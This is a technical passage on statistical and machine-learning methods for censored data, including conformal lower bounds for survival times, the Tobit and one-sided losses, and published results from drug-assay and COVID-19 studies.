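It follows that P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α for every such distribution, so a bound guaranteed for the true lifetime is also valid for the recorded one. Any improvement over the cautious shortcut can therefore only be due to chance. If the machines had a continuous feature with no predictive value, the best single bound of this kind would be 0.53 years, although the correct bound is 1.05 years.

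The proof uses the method as a test for dependence between T and C given X. The test applies the method to a data set, draws one new case, and rejects independence if the new lifetime falls below its bound. By the third premise, it rejects with probability at most α whenever T and C are independent given X. Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that with continuous features, any such test also rejects with probability at most α when T and C are dependent given X. Now suppose that every patient who would have been censored dies at that moment instead, so that the true lifetime is min(T, C). The records are the same as before, and so are the bounds. The test still rejects with probability at most α, so min(T, C) falls below the bound with at most that probability.

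A continuous feature can hide a great deal of information, which helps explain the result of Shah and Peters. Suppose the digits of a patient's blood pressure from the tenth decimal place onward determined both T and C. Given the exact blood pressure, T and C would be fixed and therefore independent. But no two patients in a data set would share the same digits, so T and C would look dependent to any analyst. A method that must be valid for every distribution in which T and C are independent given the features must be valid for this one too, so it has to guard against dependence as well.

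The obstacle disappears if the analyst knows the probability that C exceeds some cut-off for patients with given features, because C can then no longer depend on hidden digits in an arbitrary way. This probability is usually much easier to estimate than survival, since in a clinical trial it may depend only on the site, and under Type I censoring C is recorded for everyone. If C is independent of both the features and T, an exact guarantee needs no model of censoring. The obstacle also disappears when the features are few and discrete, because the analyst can compare many patients with identical values. Otherwise, the analyst has to assume that survival or censoring changes smoothly with the features or follows a model.

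### Coverage for particular patients

All these guarantees are marginal, so they can hold even when coverage is very poor in a small group. If 95% of patients have the common form of a disease and 5% have a rare form, a 90% lower bound on survival time could be correct for 94% of patients with the common form and only 14% of those with the rare one.

Conditional coverage would protect these patients, but no useful method can guarantee it without assumptions about survival. Candès and colleagues proved that this is true even if the analyst knows the joint distribution of X and C. If a method has coverage of at least 1 − α at every feature value, whatever the survival distribution, then at almost every value it must return a lower bound of zero with probability at least 1 − α. For 90% coverage, a method could return zero 90% of the time and any number the rest of the time.

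The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a method returns a bound above one month more than 10% of the time for patients in some narrow range of feature values. The range can be made so narrow that a data set of the given size almost certainly contains nobody from it. If everyone in that range died within two weeks, the data would almost certainly look the same, so the method would still return a bound above one month more than 10% of the time, and each of those bounds would be wrong. The argument does not depend on censoring, and Candès and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on fully observed targets.

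The exception is a feature value that many patients share, which suggests guaranteeing coverage for groups instead. The analyst groups patients by features, such as sex or whether they have the common or rare form of the disease, and calibrates each group's bounds on its own members. If the probability of censoring is known, coverage is then at least 1 − α within every group. The groups can overlap, and the models can be trained on all the patients together, which often works better than fitting a separate model to each group.

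Calibrating each group separately gives less precise coverage for small groups. If 5% of 1,000 calibration patients have the rare form, the group has 50 members, and perhaps only 25 of them have a long enough censoring time to be used. Those 25 are enough for a finite bound at 90%, but even if they all count equally, about one such calibration set in eleven would give a bound with real coverage below 85%. Coverage can also vary within a group, so the analyst has to decide in advance which differences between patients matter most.

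## Training models on censored labels

Conformal methods start from a fitted model, and a more accurate model usually gives narrower intervals at the same coverage, so the way the model learns from censored labels can affect interval width. Deletion and substitution change the data but not the training loss (the number that training tries to minimize). The alternative is to keep the data and change the loss so that, for a censored label, it penalizes only predictions that contradict the limit.

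### The Tobit likelihood

Many models predict a whole distribution for each case, such as a normal distribution with a mean and a standard deviation. For an exact label, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the density that the prediction gives to that value. For a censored label, the Tobit likelihood replaces the density with the probability of the whole range where the target could lie. If φ is the predicted density and Φ(z) the predicted probability of a value at or below z, the loss is:

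- −ln φ(y) for an exact value y
- −ln Φ(z) for a label "below z"
- −ln(1 − Φ(z)) for a label "above z"

*Conformal Bayes for Two-Sided Censored Gaussian Regression under Label Shift* traces the method to a 1958 paper by the economist James Tobin and uses all three terms for instruments with both a lower and an upper limit.

The loss has no term for the censoring process. The likelihood of a recorded failure at age t is the density of T at t multiplied by the probability that C exceeds t. If censoring is conditionally independent, the second factor doesn't depend on the model of T and adds only a constant to the loss. If censoring is informative, omitting that factor generally leads to the wrong distribution for T.

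Applying the correction to the machines from the earlier sections recovers their mean lifetime of 10 years. Their lifetimes are exponential, half the records are censored, and the average recorded time is 5 years. For an exponential model with mean m, the loss is ln m + t/m for a machine that fails at time t and t/m for one scrapped at time t. The average loss per machine is therefore ½ ln m + 5/m, which is smallest at m = 10, whereas deletion and substitution both gave an estimate of 5.

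Suppose an assay shows only that a compound's potency is below 5. A model that predicts a normal distribution can fit this censored label by moving its mean or by changing its spread.

| Predicted mean | Predicted standard deviation | Probability of a value below 5 | Tobit loss | One-sided squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.25 |
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.18 | 0.25 |
| 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 |
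| 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 0 |

For a censored label, a wider predicted spread lowers the Tobit loss when the predicted mean is on the wrong side of the censoring limit, and a narrower spread lowers it when the mean is on the right side. A model trained only on censored labels could therefore learn to predict an extremely narrow spread. Exact labels keep the predicted spread realistic.

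### One-sided squared error

Many neural networks predict a single number and are trained with squared error. Arany, Simm and colleagues (2022) adapted this loss to censored labels in *SparseChem*. If the label is "above z" and the prediction is μ, the loss is max(z − μ, 0)². If the label is "below z", it is min(z − μ, 0)². In the last column of the table, a prediction of 5.5 for a compound labelled "below 5" has a loss of 0.25, and any prediction under 5 has a loss of zero.

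The one-sided error is easy to add to existing software, but for compounds that the model can't tell apart, it gives the same prediction as substitution if any of them has an exact reading. For example, if their potencies are normally distributed around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the assay limit is 5, the half with exact readings average 5.80. The best single prediction is then above the limit, where a censored label adds the same error as an exact reading of 5. Both methods therefore predict 5.40, while the Tobit likelihood recovers 5. The one-sided error improves on substitution when the features identify the weak compounds, because it lets their predictions fall well below the limit.

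Arany and colleagues tested the loss on 666,299 measurements from ChEMBL, a public database of drug research. The model explained 35.8% of the variance without the censored values and 35.6% with them, a difference they describe as not significant.

### Censored quantile regression

A model can also predict the ends of an interval directly, without assuming that the targets follow a particular distribution. Quantile regression does this with an asymmetric loss. For the 90th percentile, the loss is 0.9 for a prediction one unit too low and 0.1 for a prediction one unit too high, so the prediction with the lowest average loss is the value that 90% of targets fall below.

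A censored label makes it unclear which of the two penalties applies. The statistician Stephen Portnoy proposed a solution in 2003, which Pearce and colleagues adapted to neural networks. Suppose an owner scraps a machine at 6.9 years, the age by which half of all similar machines fail. The machine had already survived to the median, so the chance that it would have failed before the 90th percentile is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. To estimate the 90th percentile, Portnoy's method therefore counts the machine as a failure at 6.9 years with weight 0.8 and as a failure at some very large value with weight 0.2. For the 30th percentile, all the weight goes to the large value, since the machine certainly lasted longer than that.

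These weights depend on the percentile at which censoring happened, which the model is itself meant to estimate. The older solution fits a separate model for each percentile, from the lowest up, and uses the earlier models to set the weights for the later ones. Pearce and colleagues train one network that predicts all the percentiles together. At each step, their method finds the predicted percentile closest to each censored value and treats the value as censored at that percentile. On 14 simulated data sets, the single network trained 12 to 34 times faster than the older method, and was significantly more accurate on eight and less accurate on three.

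They also took five data sets with real, fully known targets and artificially censored the training labels, so that they could score the predictions against true values. Their network had the lowest quantile loss on all five. A network that assumed a lognormal distribution did poorly on these data sets but well on simulated lognormal data.

Percentiles predicted separately can contradict each other, for example when the predicted 30th percentile is higher than the 70th. *Non-Crossing Deep Quantile Regression for Distributional Survival Prediction* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by having the network predict the lowest percentile and then a series of positive steps up from it. The loss uses only the uncensored cases and multiplies each by a censoring weight, so a patient with a long recorded survival also represents similar patients who left the study. The weights the paper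 describes come from a single censoring curve for all patients, which is correct only if censoring doesn't depend on the features.

### Survival models

Medical researchers more often use models designed for survival times. The Cox model describes the hazard, the rate at which patients who are still alive die at a given moment. It multiplies a baseline hazard, shared by everyone, by a factor that depends on the patient's features. Training compares each patient who is observed to die with everyone still under observation at that time. A censored patient is included in these comparisons until she leaves the study, so her record contributes to training even though her time of death is unknown. In an accelerated failure time model, features stretch or compress the time scale. If the logarithm of survival time is normally distributed, the model's likelihood is the Tobit likelihood on a logarithmic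 scale.

Neural Cox models replace the Cox model's linear function of the features with a neural network. *Isotonic Survival Regression* (Jain, Zhang and Bates, 2026) reports that these models are popular because they can take scans and clinical notes as input, but that their predicted survival probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match the actual frequencies. A model can rank patients correctly and still overestimate every patient's chance of surviving five years. Jain and colleagues use held-out data to correct the probabilities while keeping the ranking. Their correction is doubly robust, but it assumes that censoring is conditionally independent and that a patient with a higher risk score never has a better chance of surviving to any given time.

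### Language models

A language model writes a number one digit at a time and assigns a probability to each digit. *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (Yan, Miao et al., 2026) uses these probabilities to calculate the Tobit likelihood exactly. A three-digit number is above 684 if its first digit is above 6, if it starts with 6 and its second digit is above 8, or if it starts with 68 and its third digit is above 4. Adding the probabilities of these three cases gives the tail probability without listing the 315 three-digit numbers above 684.

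In one experiment, a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained on public measurements of hERG inhibition, the heart side effect that AstraZeneca also tests for. About 30% of the training labels were censored, giving only a limit on the value. The test score was the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each report, so lower is better. Training on exact labels alone gave an overall score of 5.08, and including the censored labels lowered it to 4.68. The whole gain came from the censored test reports, where the score fell from 2.08 to 0.82. On the exact reports it rose slightly, from 6.79 to 6.86.

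### Data noise and model ignorance

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Data noise (aleatoric uncertainty) is the variation among cases with the same features, such as the differences between repeated tests of one compound. Model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty) comes from having too few similar training cases, and it shrinks with more data.

There are several ways to estimate them:

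- A mean-variance network has two outputs, the predicted value and the variance around it. The variance estimates data noise.
- An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points. The spread of their predictions estimates ignorance.
- Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and then runs it many times with random parts switched off. The spread between runs plays the same role as in an ensemble.
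- A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution for each of its internal weights instead of one value. The spread comes from drawing many sets of weights.

A prediction interval needs to account for both the noise in the targets and the spread of the ensemble's predicted means. Suppose the members of an ensemble predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and their predicted means have a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. If the noise and the predicted means are normally distributed and both estimates are right, a 90% interval based only on the spread of the means would cover 81% of new targets, and one based only on the noise would cover 68%.

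A censored label affects the predicted noise and the ensemble spread differently. With the Tobit likelihood, it changes the predicted noise directly, as in the table above. With the one-sided error, there is no predicted noise, but the label can change the spread. Suppose two members of an ensemble predict 5.8 and 5.5 for a compound whose potency is below 5. Training pushes both down to the limit or below it, so they agree more. If they predict 4.5 and 2.0, both already have zero loss, so the label doesn't change their disagreement. That is reasonable, because the label doesn't show which one is right. But how much they disagree below the limit then depends mostly on the random starting points, the training settings and whatever the networks learned from other compounds.

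*Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* measures how much a new label would reduce the model's uncertainty. It adds the reduction from finding out whether the label is censored to the reduction from the recorded value. If the model already predicts with high confidence that a compound's potency is far below the measurement limit, testing that compound again would reduce its uncertainty very little.

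### Fifteen assays at AstraZeneca

Svensson and colleagues tested these methods on a much larger collection of real drug data from 15 assays. Seven assays measured potency against the intended targets of particular projects, with 5,082 to 14,605 compounds each. The other eight measured general properties such as solubility and side effects, with 12,875 to 92,161 compounds each.

The researchers sorted each assay by date and cut it into five parts of similar size. They trained on the first one, two or three parts, tuned the models on the next part, and tested on the one after that. This imitates how a company uses a model, which is to predict results for compounds that nobody has tested yet, and it exposes the models to changes over time. In *Temporal Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Under Distribution Shift* (2025), Svensson, Friesacher and colleagues had found that the results of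 project-specific assays shifted from one period to the next, while those of side-effect assays shared between projects stayed much the same.

Each model was trained twice, with and without the censored labels. The ensemble of 50 networks, the dropout network and the Bayesian network used the one-sided error, and the mean-variance networks used the Tobit likelihood. Thirteen assays had censored labels, and each had three training periods, which gave 39 comparisons per model. The models were scored on the full test sets, including censored results, using the Tobit loss and the one-sided squared error. Unless stated otherwise, the table gives the average change from adding censored labels for assays with more than 35% of labels censored.

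| Model | Uncertainty scored | Tobit loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Ignorance | 52% better | About 20% better |
| Dropout | Ignorance | 48% better | About 20% better |
| Bayesian network | Ignorance | 24% better (assays above 13% censored) | About 20% better |
| Mean-variance network | Noise | 34% better | About 30% worse (all assays) |
| Ensemble of mean-variance networks | Ignorance | 56% better | About 30% worse (all assays) |

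The percentages for the Tobit loss are useful for comparing models but have no direct meaning, because changing the measurement units adds a constant to the loss for exact values, which changes the percentage. The improvement was small where few labels were censored. For permeability (8% censored) and solubility (11%), the censored labels did not help most of the models.

The gain also depended on having censored results in the test set. When the researchers scored only the exact test labels, adding censored labels to the training data mostly brought no improvement. The ensemble and the dropout network typically became less accurate, and the mean-variance networks almost always got worse. The one-sided error is zero for predictions beyond the limit, so the Tobit loss probably pulled predictions for measurable compounds too far toward the censored side. Svensson and colleagues argue that the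 full test set is the realistic one because nobody knows in advance which compounds will give a censored result. That is a fair argument if the model is used to choose which compounds to test, but a chemist who cares mainly about potent compounds, whose values the assay can measure, has less reason to prefer the model trained with censored labels.

They then compared the models, all of which were trained on the censored labels except two baselines, a random forest and a method called evidential learning. Across the 45 combinations of assay and training period, the ensemble was among the most accurate in 28 and the Bayesian network in 19. The Bayesian network was among the best at estimating ignorance in 35 combinations, and the ensemble of mean-variance networks was among the best at estimating noise in 39.

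The researchers counted how many test errors fell inside each model's uncertainty intervals at several levels between 0 and 100%. Intervals based on epistemic uncertainty (the model's lack of knowledge) were generally much less accurate than those based on data noise. Many of the ensembles' intervals were too narrow, with the random forest the worst, while the Bayesian network did well on the three liver-enzyme assays and many of the project assays. Some overconfidence is expected because an ensemble's spread leaves out data noise. The counts treat any prediction on the correct side of a censoring limit as having no error, so they may make the models look better than they are on heavily censored assays.

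As the hERG training data grew from one part to three, the Bayesian network's largest ignorance estimate fell from 0.48 to 0.36, as it should if the estimate reflects a lack of data. The researchers also compared the noise estimates with the variation between repeated tests of the same compound, for 712 compounds in the hERG assay and 1,712 in one of the project assays, and found that compounds with more variable results did not get higher noise estimates. The noise estimates also changed with the amount of training data, although data noise should not depend on it. A chemist therefore can't rely on the predicted noise to identify compounds with unreliable measurements, even if the intervals are about right on average.

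### When the model has the right form

Hoffmann, Ekstrøm and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Process Regression for Value-Censored Functional and Longitudinal Data*, simulated 1,000 smooth random curves from a Gaussian process, took noisy readings along each one, and censored the highest quarter of the readings. They then fitted a Gaussian process of the same kind, treating each censored reading as a lower bound, and measured how often its 95% intervals contained the true curve.

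| Readings per curve | Coverage at uncensored points | Coverage at censored points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 94% | 93% |
| 200 | 94% | 93% |
| 300 | 94% | 93% |

The small shortfall may come partly from the fitting method, which treats the estimated smoothness and noise level as exact. The method therefore handles censoring well when its assumptions hold. In Zhang and colleagues' borehole experiment, by contrast, similar models missed most of the readings above the limit.

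The simulation by Hoffmann and colleagues made the task easier by drawing its data from the same family of curves that the model assumes. The task was also easier because the curves rise and fall quickly, so most censored stretches were short, with exact readings on either side to guide the model. The borehole data had no exact readings above the limit. The simulation's intervals are also for the underlying curve, so they are narrower than prediction intervals for a new reading would be.

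Hoffmann and colleagues also applied the method to 365 measurements of the amount of HIV in 44 patients' blood. Of these measurements, 30% were below the detection limit of 50 copies per milliliter. Treating the limit as a measured value gave very different curves. Nobody knows the true values below the limit, so nobody can check from these data whether the new intervals contain them.

### The tail comes from the model

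None of these methods guarantees coverage. A censored label gives information about how much probability lies beyond the limit but not how it is spread there, so the spread depends on the distribution shape the model assumes.

Suppose a study follows every machine for 6.9 years, by which time half have failed. An exponential model with a mean of 10 years fits the records perfectly. Models in which the failure rate doubles or halves after 6.9 years fit equally well, because all three give the same probabilities to everything the study could record. Their Tobit losses are identical, but their 90% upper bounds are 23.0 years for the constant rate, 15.0 for the rate that doubles and 39.1 for the rate that halves. If the true rate stays constant, the 15-year bound covers only 78% of machines. Adding machines to the study wouldn't distinguish these models, but following the machines for longer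 would.

Yan and colleagues proved a general version of this. The average loss is smallest for any model that predicts the right probabilities for the possible reports. Two models that give the same probabilities for the reports but different predictions for the underlying values have the same loss. In their simulation without exact labels, the values ran from −2 to 2 but they drew the thresholds at random between −1.5 and 1.5, so the reports left some tail probabilities undetermined.

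Quantile regression doesn't assume a distribution shape, but it still has to assign values to the censored cases. Pearce and colleagues set the large value to 1.2 times the largest recorded time, or 8.3 years for the machines. With the correct weights, every prediction between 6.9 and 8.3 years then has the same loss for the 90th percentile, so a bound labeled 90% would cover between 50% and 56% of machines. They warn that care is needed when the data leave the higher percentiles undefined. Huang and colleagues note that limited follow-up can prevent the average survival time from being determined, while percentiles within the observed range remain available. Their censoring weights don't help beyond that range, because it has no observed events to weight.

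The same problem affects lower bounds in drug discovery. In the potency example, with a limit of 5, the Tobit likelihood fits a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a 90% lower bound of 3.72. But suppose 30% of the compounds have no effect on the target and a true potency near 2, while another 20% lie between 4 and 5. The records would look the same, so the model would give the same bound, but only 70% of compounds would exceed it.

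An interval's endpoint is more reliable when it lies within the observed range, because the model can be checked against exact values there. But a model that has the wrong form or too little data can be overconfident anywhere. The usual remedy is to adjust the intervals on held-out data, as conformal prediction does. Svensson and colleagues considered recalibrating their uncertainty estimates but left it for later work, because it isn't obvious how to do this when many of the held-out labels are censored.

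## Guaranteed lower bounds when every censoring time is known

Analysts can adjust a model on held-out cases with censored labels if they know every case's censoring time. They choose a short follow-up period, such as 14 days, and keep only the cases that could have been observed for at least that long. Each remaining patient's record shows whether she died within 14 days, even if she was still alive when the study closed.

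Candès and colleagues used this idea in a method for Type I censoring called conformalized survival analysis, which converts the output of any survival model into a lower predictive bound. For a target coverage of 1 − α, it works like this:

1. Split the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit a model that predicts a low percentile of survival time from the features (the 10th for 90% coverage). Choose a threshold c₀, and estimate c(x), the probability that C is at least c₀ for a case with features x.
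3. Keep the calibration cases with C ≥ c₀. The score of each one is its predicted percentile minus min(T, c₀).
4. Give each kept case the censoring weight 1/c(x).
5. Find q, the weighted (1 − α) quantile of the scores.
6. For a new case, report the predicted percentile minus q, or c₀ if that is smaller.

The result is a bound on min(T, c₀). T is never smaller than min(T, c₀), so the bound is also valid for T.

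### Why only the features shift

Keeping only the cases with C ≥ c₀ changes the mix of patients. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients. All the patients at hospital A have C ≥ c₀, but only a third of those at hospital B do, because it joined the study late. Three-quarters of the kept cases then come from hospital A.

The kept patients must not also differ from other patients with the same features in how long they live, because weights based on features couldn't correct that. Conditional independence rules it out: among patients with the same features, those with C ≥ c₀ have the same distribution of T as the rest. The analyst also knows min(T, c₀) exactly for every kept case, because the recorded value min(T, C) can fall short of T only at C, which is at or beyond c₀. The joint distribution of features and capped survival time is therefore:

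- among kept cases, P(x | C ≥ c₀) × P(min(T, c₀) | x)
- among all cases, P(x) × P(min(T, c₀) | x)

Only the distribution of the features differs. By Bayes' rule, the ratio that converts one into the other is

P(x) / P(x | C ≥ c₀) = P(C ≥ c₀) / c(x).

The numerator is the same for every case, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one, leaving 1/c(x). In the example, A's patients get a weight of 1 and B's get 3, which restores the equal balance between the hospitals.

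The cap at c₀ is essential for calibration because the kept cases, which are selected by C, have a different distribution of uncapped recorded times. In the machine example from earlier sections, 37% of all machines have a recorded time of at least five years, but the share is 61% among machines with C of at least five years. Weighting by features could not correct this difference, because C is independent of everything else.

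### The weighted quantile

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features that leaves the target's distribution given the features unchanged. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) extended conformal prediction to this case in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

Ordinary conformal prediction relies on the new case being equally likely to have any rank among the scores. Under covariate shift, if we see the kept cases and the new case together without knowing which one is new, the probability that a given case is the new one is proportional to its weight, because cases with high weights are more common in the target population than among the kept cases. The new score is therefore like a random draw from the weighted list, so it is at or below the weighted (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Because the new score is unknown, the method treats it as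 infinite, which can only make q larger.

In an example with a 70% target, c₀ = 14 days and six kept patients, the model predicts the 30th percentile of survival time.

| Patient | Predicted percentile (days) | min(T, 14) | Score | c(x) | Weight | Running share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | −6 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 9 | 14 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 11 | 14 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
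| 4 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1/3 | 3 | 90% |
| New | 10 | Unknown | ∞ | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The running share first reaches 70% at patient 6, so q is 4 and the new patient's bound is 10 − 4 = 6 days. Without the weights, each row would count for a seventh, so the running share would reach 71% at patient 5. Then q would be 1 and the bound would be 9 days. That bound is too high because the model overestimated the survival of patients 5 and 6, and patients like them are more common in the population than among the kept cases.

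Leaving out the new patient's row wouldn't change q in this example, but it can make the bound too high in other cases. Pournaderi (2026) gives an example in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* with ten equally weighted scores and a 90% target. The 90% quantile of the ten scores alone is the ninth smallest, and a new score falls at or below it with a probability of only 9/11, or 82%.

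Tibshirani's group tested the weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials they split the data at random, then drew a second test set in which some feature values were more common than in the calibration set. At a 90% target, unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of the ordinary test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. With the true weights, coverage of the shifted cases rose to 90.8% but varied more from trial to trial, which they attribute to a smaller effective sample size. This size is often estimated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives 81/17, or about 4.8, for the six patients in the table.

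### Choosing the threshold

A low c₀ limits how high the bound can go, and a high c₀ leaves few cases to calibrate on. In the machine example, lifetimes and censoring times are independent, each with a mean of 10 years, and the correct 90% lower bound is 1.05 years. The table shows the results with 1,000 calibration machines. No weights are needed because C doesn't depend on any feature.

| Threshold c₀ (years) | Machines kept | Typical bound (years) | Real coverage (average ± standard deviation) |
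|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 951 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 2 | 819 | 1.05 | 90% ± 1.0 points |
| 10 | 368 | 1.05 | 90% ± 1.5 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1.05 | 90% ± 4.1 points |

Substitution gives 0.53 years, so setting the threshold c₀ to 0.5 is worse than not using the method. Once c₀ is above the correct bound, raising it further only discards data.

To choose the threshold c₀, Candès and colleagues hold out a quarter of the training set, try several values on the rest, and keep the one that gives the highest average lower bound on the held-out quarter. This choice does not use the calibration set, so the guarantees below still apply. Candès and colleagues also prove that choosing c₀ on the calibration set instead is approximately valid in large samples if the weights are known and not too extreme.

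The gain over substitution can be large. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (Hong, 2026) applied a fixed-threshold method, adapted to general right-censoring, to survival models that use images of tumor tissue. In one group of kidney cancer patients, the average median bound was 313 days, compared with 135 days from substitution, but there was no clear gain in the lung cancer groups.

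### What the guarantees require

If C is independent of both the features and the survival time, every weight is equal, and the bound is guaranteed to have coverage of at least 1 − α for any sample size and any survival model, however poor. The cases must also be independent draws from one population, a condition that a trial at a single site may come close to meeting.

If C depends on the features but is independent of survival given the features, the guarantee is still exact when the analyst knows c(x). This doesn't contradict the theorem that conditional independence alone can't improve on substitution, because c(x) is extra information.

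Usually the analyst has to estimate c(x). Candès and colleagues give a limit on the damage this can do. If w is the true weight and ŵ the estimated one, both scaled to average 1 among the kept cases, then coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

In the two-hospital example, the true weights are 2/3 for A and 2 for B. If the analyst ignores them by setting both to 1, the formula guarantees only 65% coverage at a 90% target. If the analyst estimates that 40% of B's patients have enough follow-up, when the true share is a third, the guarantee is 85.5%. These are worst cases, and real coverage may be much closer to 90%.

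Coverage can also hold with bad weights if the survival model is accurate. If the predicted 10th percentile of min(T, c₀) is correct for every patient, 90% of the patients with any given features live at least that long, so 90% of the scores in every group are zero or below. Counting some groups more than others doesn't change that share. The weighted quantile is therefore close to zero, and the bound is close to the correct percentile.

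This is why the method is doubly robust: its coverage is approximately valid if either c(x) or the survival percentile is estimated well. The formal result says that coverage reaches at least 1 − α as both the training and calibration sets grow, if one of these conditions holds:

- The average error in 1/c(x) shrinks to zero.
- The average error in the predicted percentile shrinks to zero, even after multiplying each patient's error by the true or estimated 1/c(x). Survival times must also be spread smoothly around that percentile.

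When the percentile is accurate, coverage is approximately right for patients with given features, not just on average. In a randomized trial with known c(x), for example, an analyst could estimate the percentile with a Cox model, and the bounds would still hold on average if the model were wrong.

Double robustness depends on the score as well as on conditional independence. A score based on the predicted average survival time is generally not doubly robust, because the gap between the average and the 10th percentile varies between patients. Candès and colleagues prove double robustness for the percentile score described above and for a score based on the model's whole predicted distribution. The second score moves the bound to a lower or higher percentile of that distribution instead of subtracting a fixed number of days.

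### Simulations

Candès and colleagues checked coverage against known survival times by simulating four kinds of data, with one or 100 features and with noise that was constant or varied between patients. The logarithm of survival time was normally distributed. For each kind of data, they generated 200 datasets with 3,000 training and 3,000 test cases. The conformal methods used half of the training cases for calibration.

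Censoring was heavy. In the one-feature data with constant noise, the median survival time ranged from 7 to 15 depending on the feature, but the average censoring time was only 2.5. The true 10th percentile of survival time ranged from 1.1 to 2.3, below the average censoring time, so a 90% lower bound could still be estimated.

With a 90% coverage target, the Cox model, an accelerated failure time model that assumed the wrong noise distribution, three forms of censored quantile regression and a censored random forest all fell short in most cases. Conformal prediction with substitution always reached 90%, but its bounds were close to zero. Both versions of the new method had coverage very close to 90%, and their bounds were fairly close to the true 10th percentile. Their coverage was also about right across patients with different amounts of noise when there was one feature, and slightly uneven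 when there were 100.

However, these simulations are a weak test of the censoring weights because C had the same distribution for every case, so the method didn't need the weights it estimated. Errors in such weights are harmless if they give more weight to cases with larger scores, since that only lowers the bound.

### The COVID-19 study

Candès and colleagues ran a harder test on data from UK Biobank, a research database of half a million British volunteers. They used all 14,861 participants who had tested positive for COVID-19 before January 21, 2021, of whom 484 had died of the disease. The censoring time was the number of days from the test to January 21. The features were age, sex, body mass index, waist size and four existing health conditions. They set the target coverage to 99% because doctors might use the bounds in high-stakes decisions, and they set c₀ to 14 days.

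About 97% of the survival times were censored, so estimating a median from these data would have required strong assumptions. A 99% lower bound needs only the time by which the first 1% of similar patients die, and for many patients that time fell within the observed range.

The researchers first replaced part of the data with simulated values, so that they could check the bounds against known answers. They did this in two ways, each with 100 random splits into training and test data:

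- They treated the recorded times as true survival times and generated new censoring times that tended to be shorter for older patients. By their formula, the chance of at least 14 days of follow-up was 50% for a 50-year-old of one sex and 28% for an 80-year-old of the other, so the weights mattered.
- They kept the real censoring times and generated new survival times from age and sex.

The new method had coverage close to 99% in both experiments, and roughly the right coverage in each of ten groups of patients with different predicted risk. Substitution gave bounds that were too cautious in both experiments. The accelerated failure time model had the right coverage in the first experiment, but its bounds were too cautious in the second, even though its assumed form was correct there.

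The bounds mostly ranked patients in the same order as a Cox model's risk score, except that the half of patients with the lowest predicted risk all had a bound of 14 days because of the cap. For them, the method shows only that at least 99% should survive two weeks.

On the real survival times, the researchers could only bracket the coverage, but the bracket was narrow and close to 99%.

### Letting the threshold vary

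A single threshold c₀ works badly when patients differ a lot in follow-up. Suppose hospital A has followed every patient for five years and hospital B for six months. With c₀ at six months, no bound can exceed six months, even for patients at A who will almost certainly live for years. With c₀ at two years, no patient from B qualifies for the calibration set, so patients at B get infinite weight and a lower bound of zero.

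Gui, Hore and colleagues (2023), in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, removed the need for a common threshold. Their method starts from a model that predicts every percentile of survival time, not just the 10th. Each percentile a gives a candidate bound for every patient. A calibration patient can be used to test the candidate if her censoring time is at least as long as her own candidate bound, because her record then shows whether she died before it. The estimated miss rate of the candidate is

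(total weight of usable patients who died before their bound) / (total weight of usable patients),

where the weight is one over the probability that a patient with those features has long enough follow-up. The method raises a from zero until the estimated miss rate first exceeds α, and uses the highest percentile before that point.

For example, suppose the calibration set has 40 patients from a hospital with long follow-up and 60 from one where follow-up is shorter and varies. At the 8th percentile, all 40 of the first group are usable, and 30 of the second group are usable with a weight of 2. If 3 patients in the first group and 2 in the second died before their bounds, the estimated miss rate is (3 + 4)/(40 + 60) = 7%. At the 10th percentile the candidate bounds are longer, so only 24 of the second group are usable, with a weight of 2.5. If 4 patients in the first group and 3 in the second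 died before their bounds, the estimate is (4 + 7.5)/(40 + 60) = 11.5%. This is above the 10% that a 90% target allows, so the method would use a percentile below the 10th.

Gui and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of simulated data, using 100 datasets of each kind, each with 1,000 training and 1,000 calibration cases. In three of the four one-feature settings, all but the simplest, the Cox model's coverage was too low. The conformal methods started from the same Cox model. The fixed threshold gave valid bounds, but they were lower than those from the adaptive threshold, especially in those three settings. In the two ten-feature settings, the fixed-threshold bounds varied a lot between datasets, while the adaptive bounds varied much less and had almost exactly 90% coverage.

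The problem can occur even when average follow-up varies little with the feature. In one setting, the average censoring time falls only from 3.2 to 2.9 as the feature goes from its lowest to its highest value, but the true 10th percentile of survival time rises from 0.5 to 3.9. A fixed threshold high enough for the long-lived cases would keep only 26% to 30% of the data, although the short-lived cases need very little follow-up.

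They also tried the method on 2,476 users of a mobile app over three weeks, predicting when each user would start a 14th active day, a time that was censored for 19.7% of them. At a 90% target, coverage was almost exactly 90% with adaptive thresholds, slightly above 90% and more variable with a fixed threshold, and below 90% for the Cox model and a random forest. Substitution was only slightly too cautious because few users were censored.

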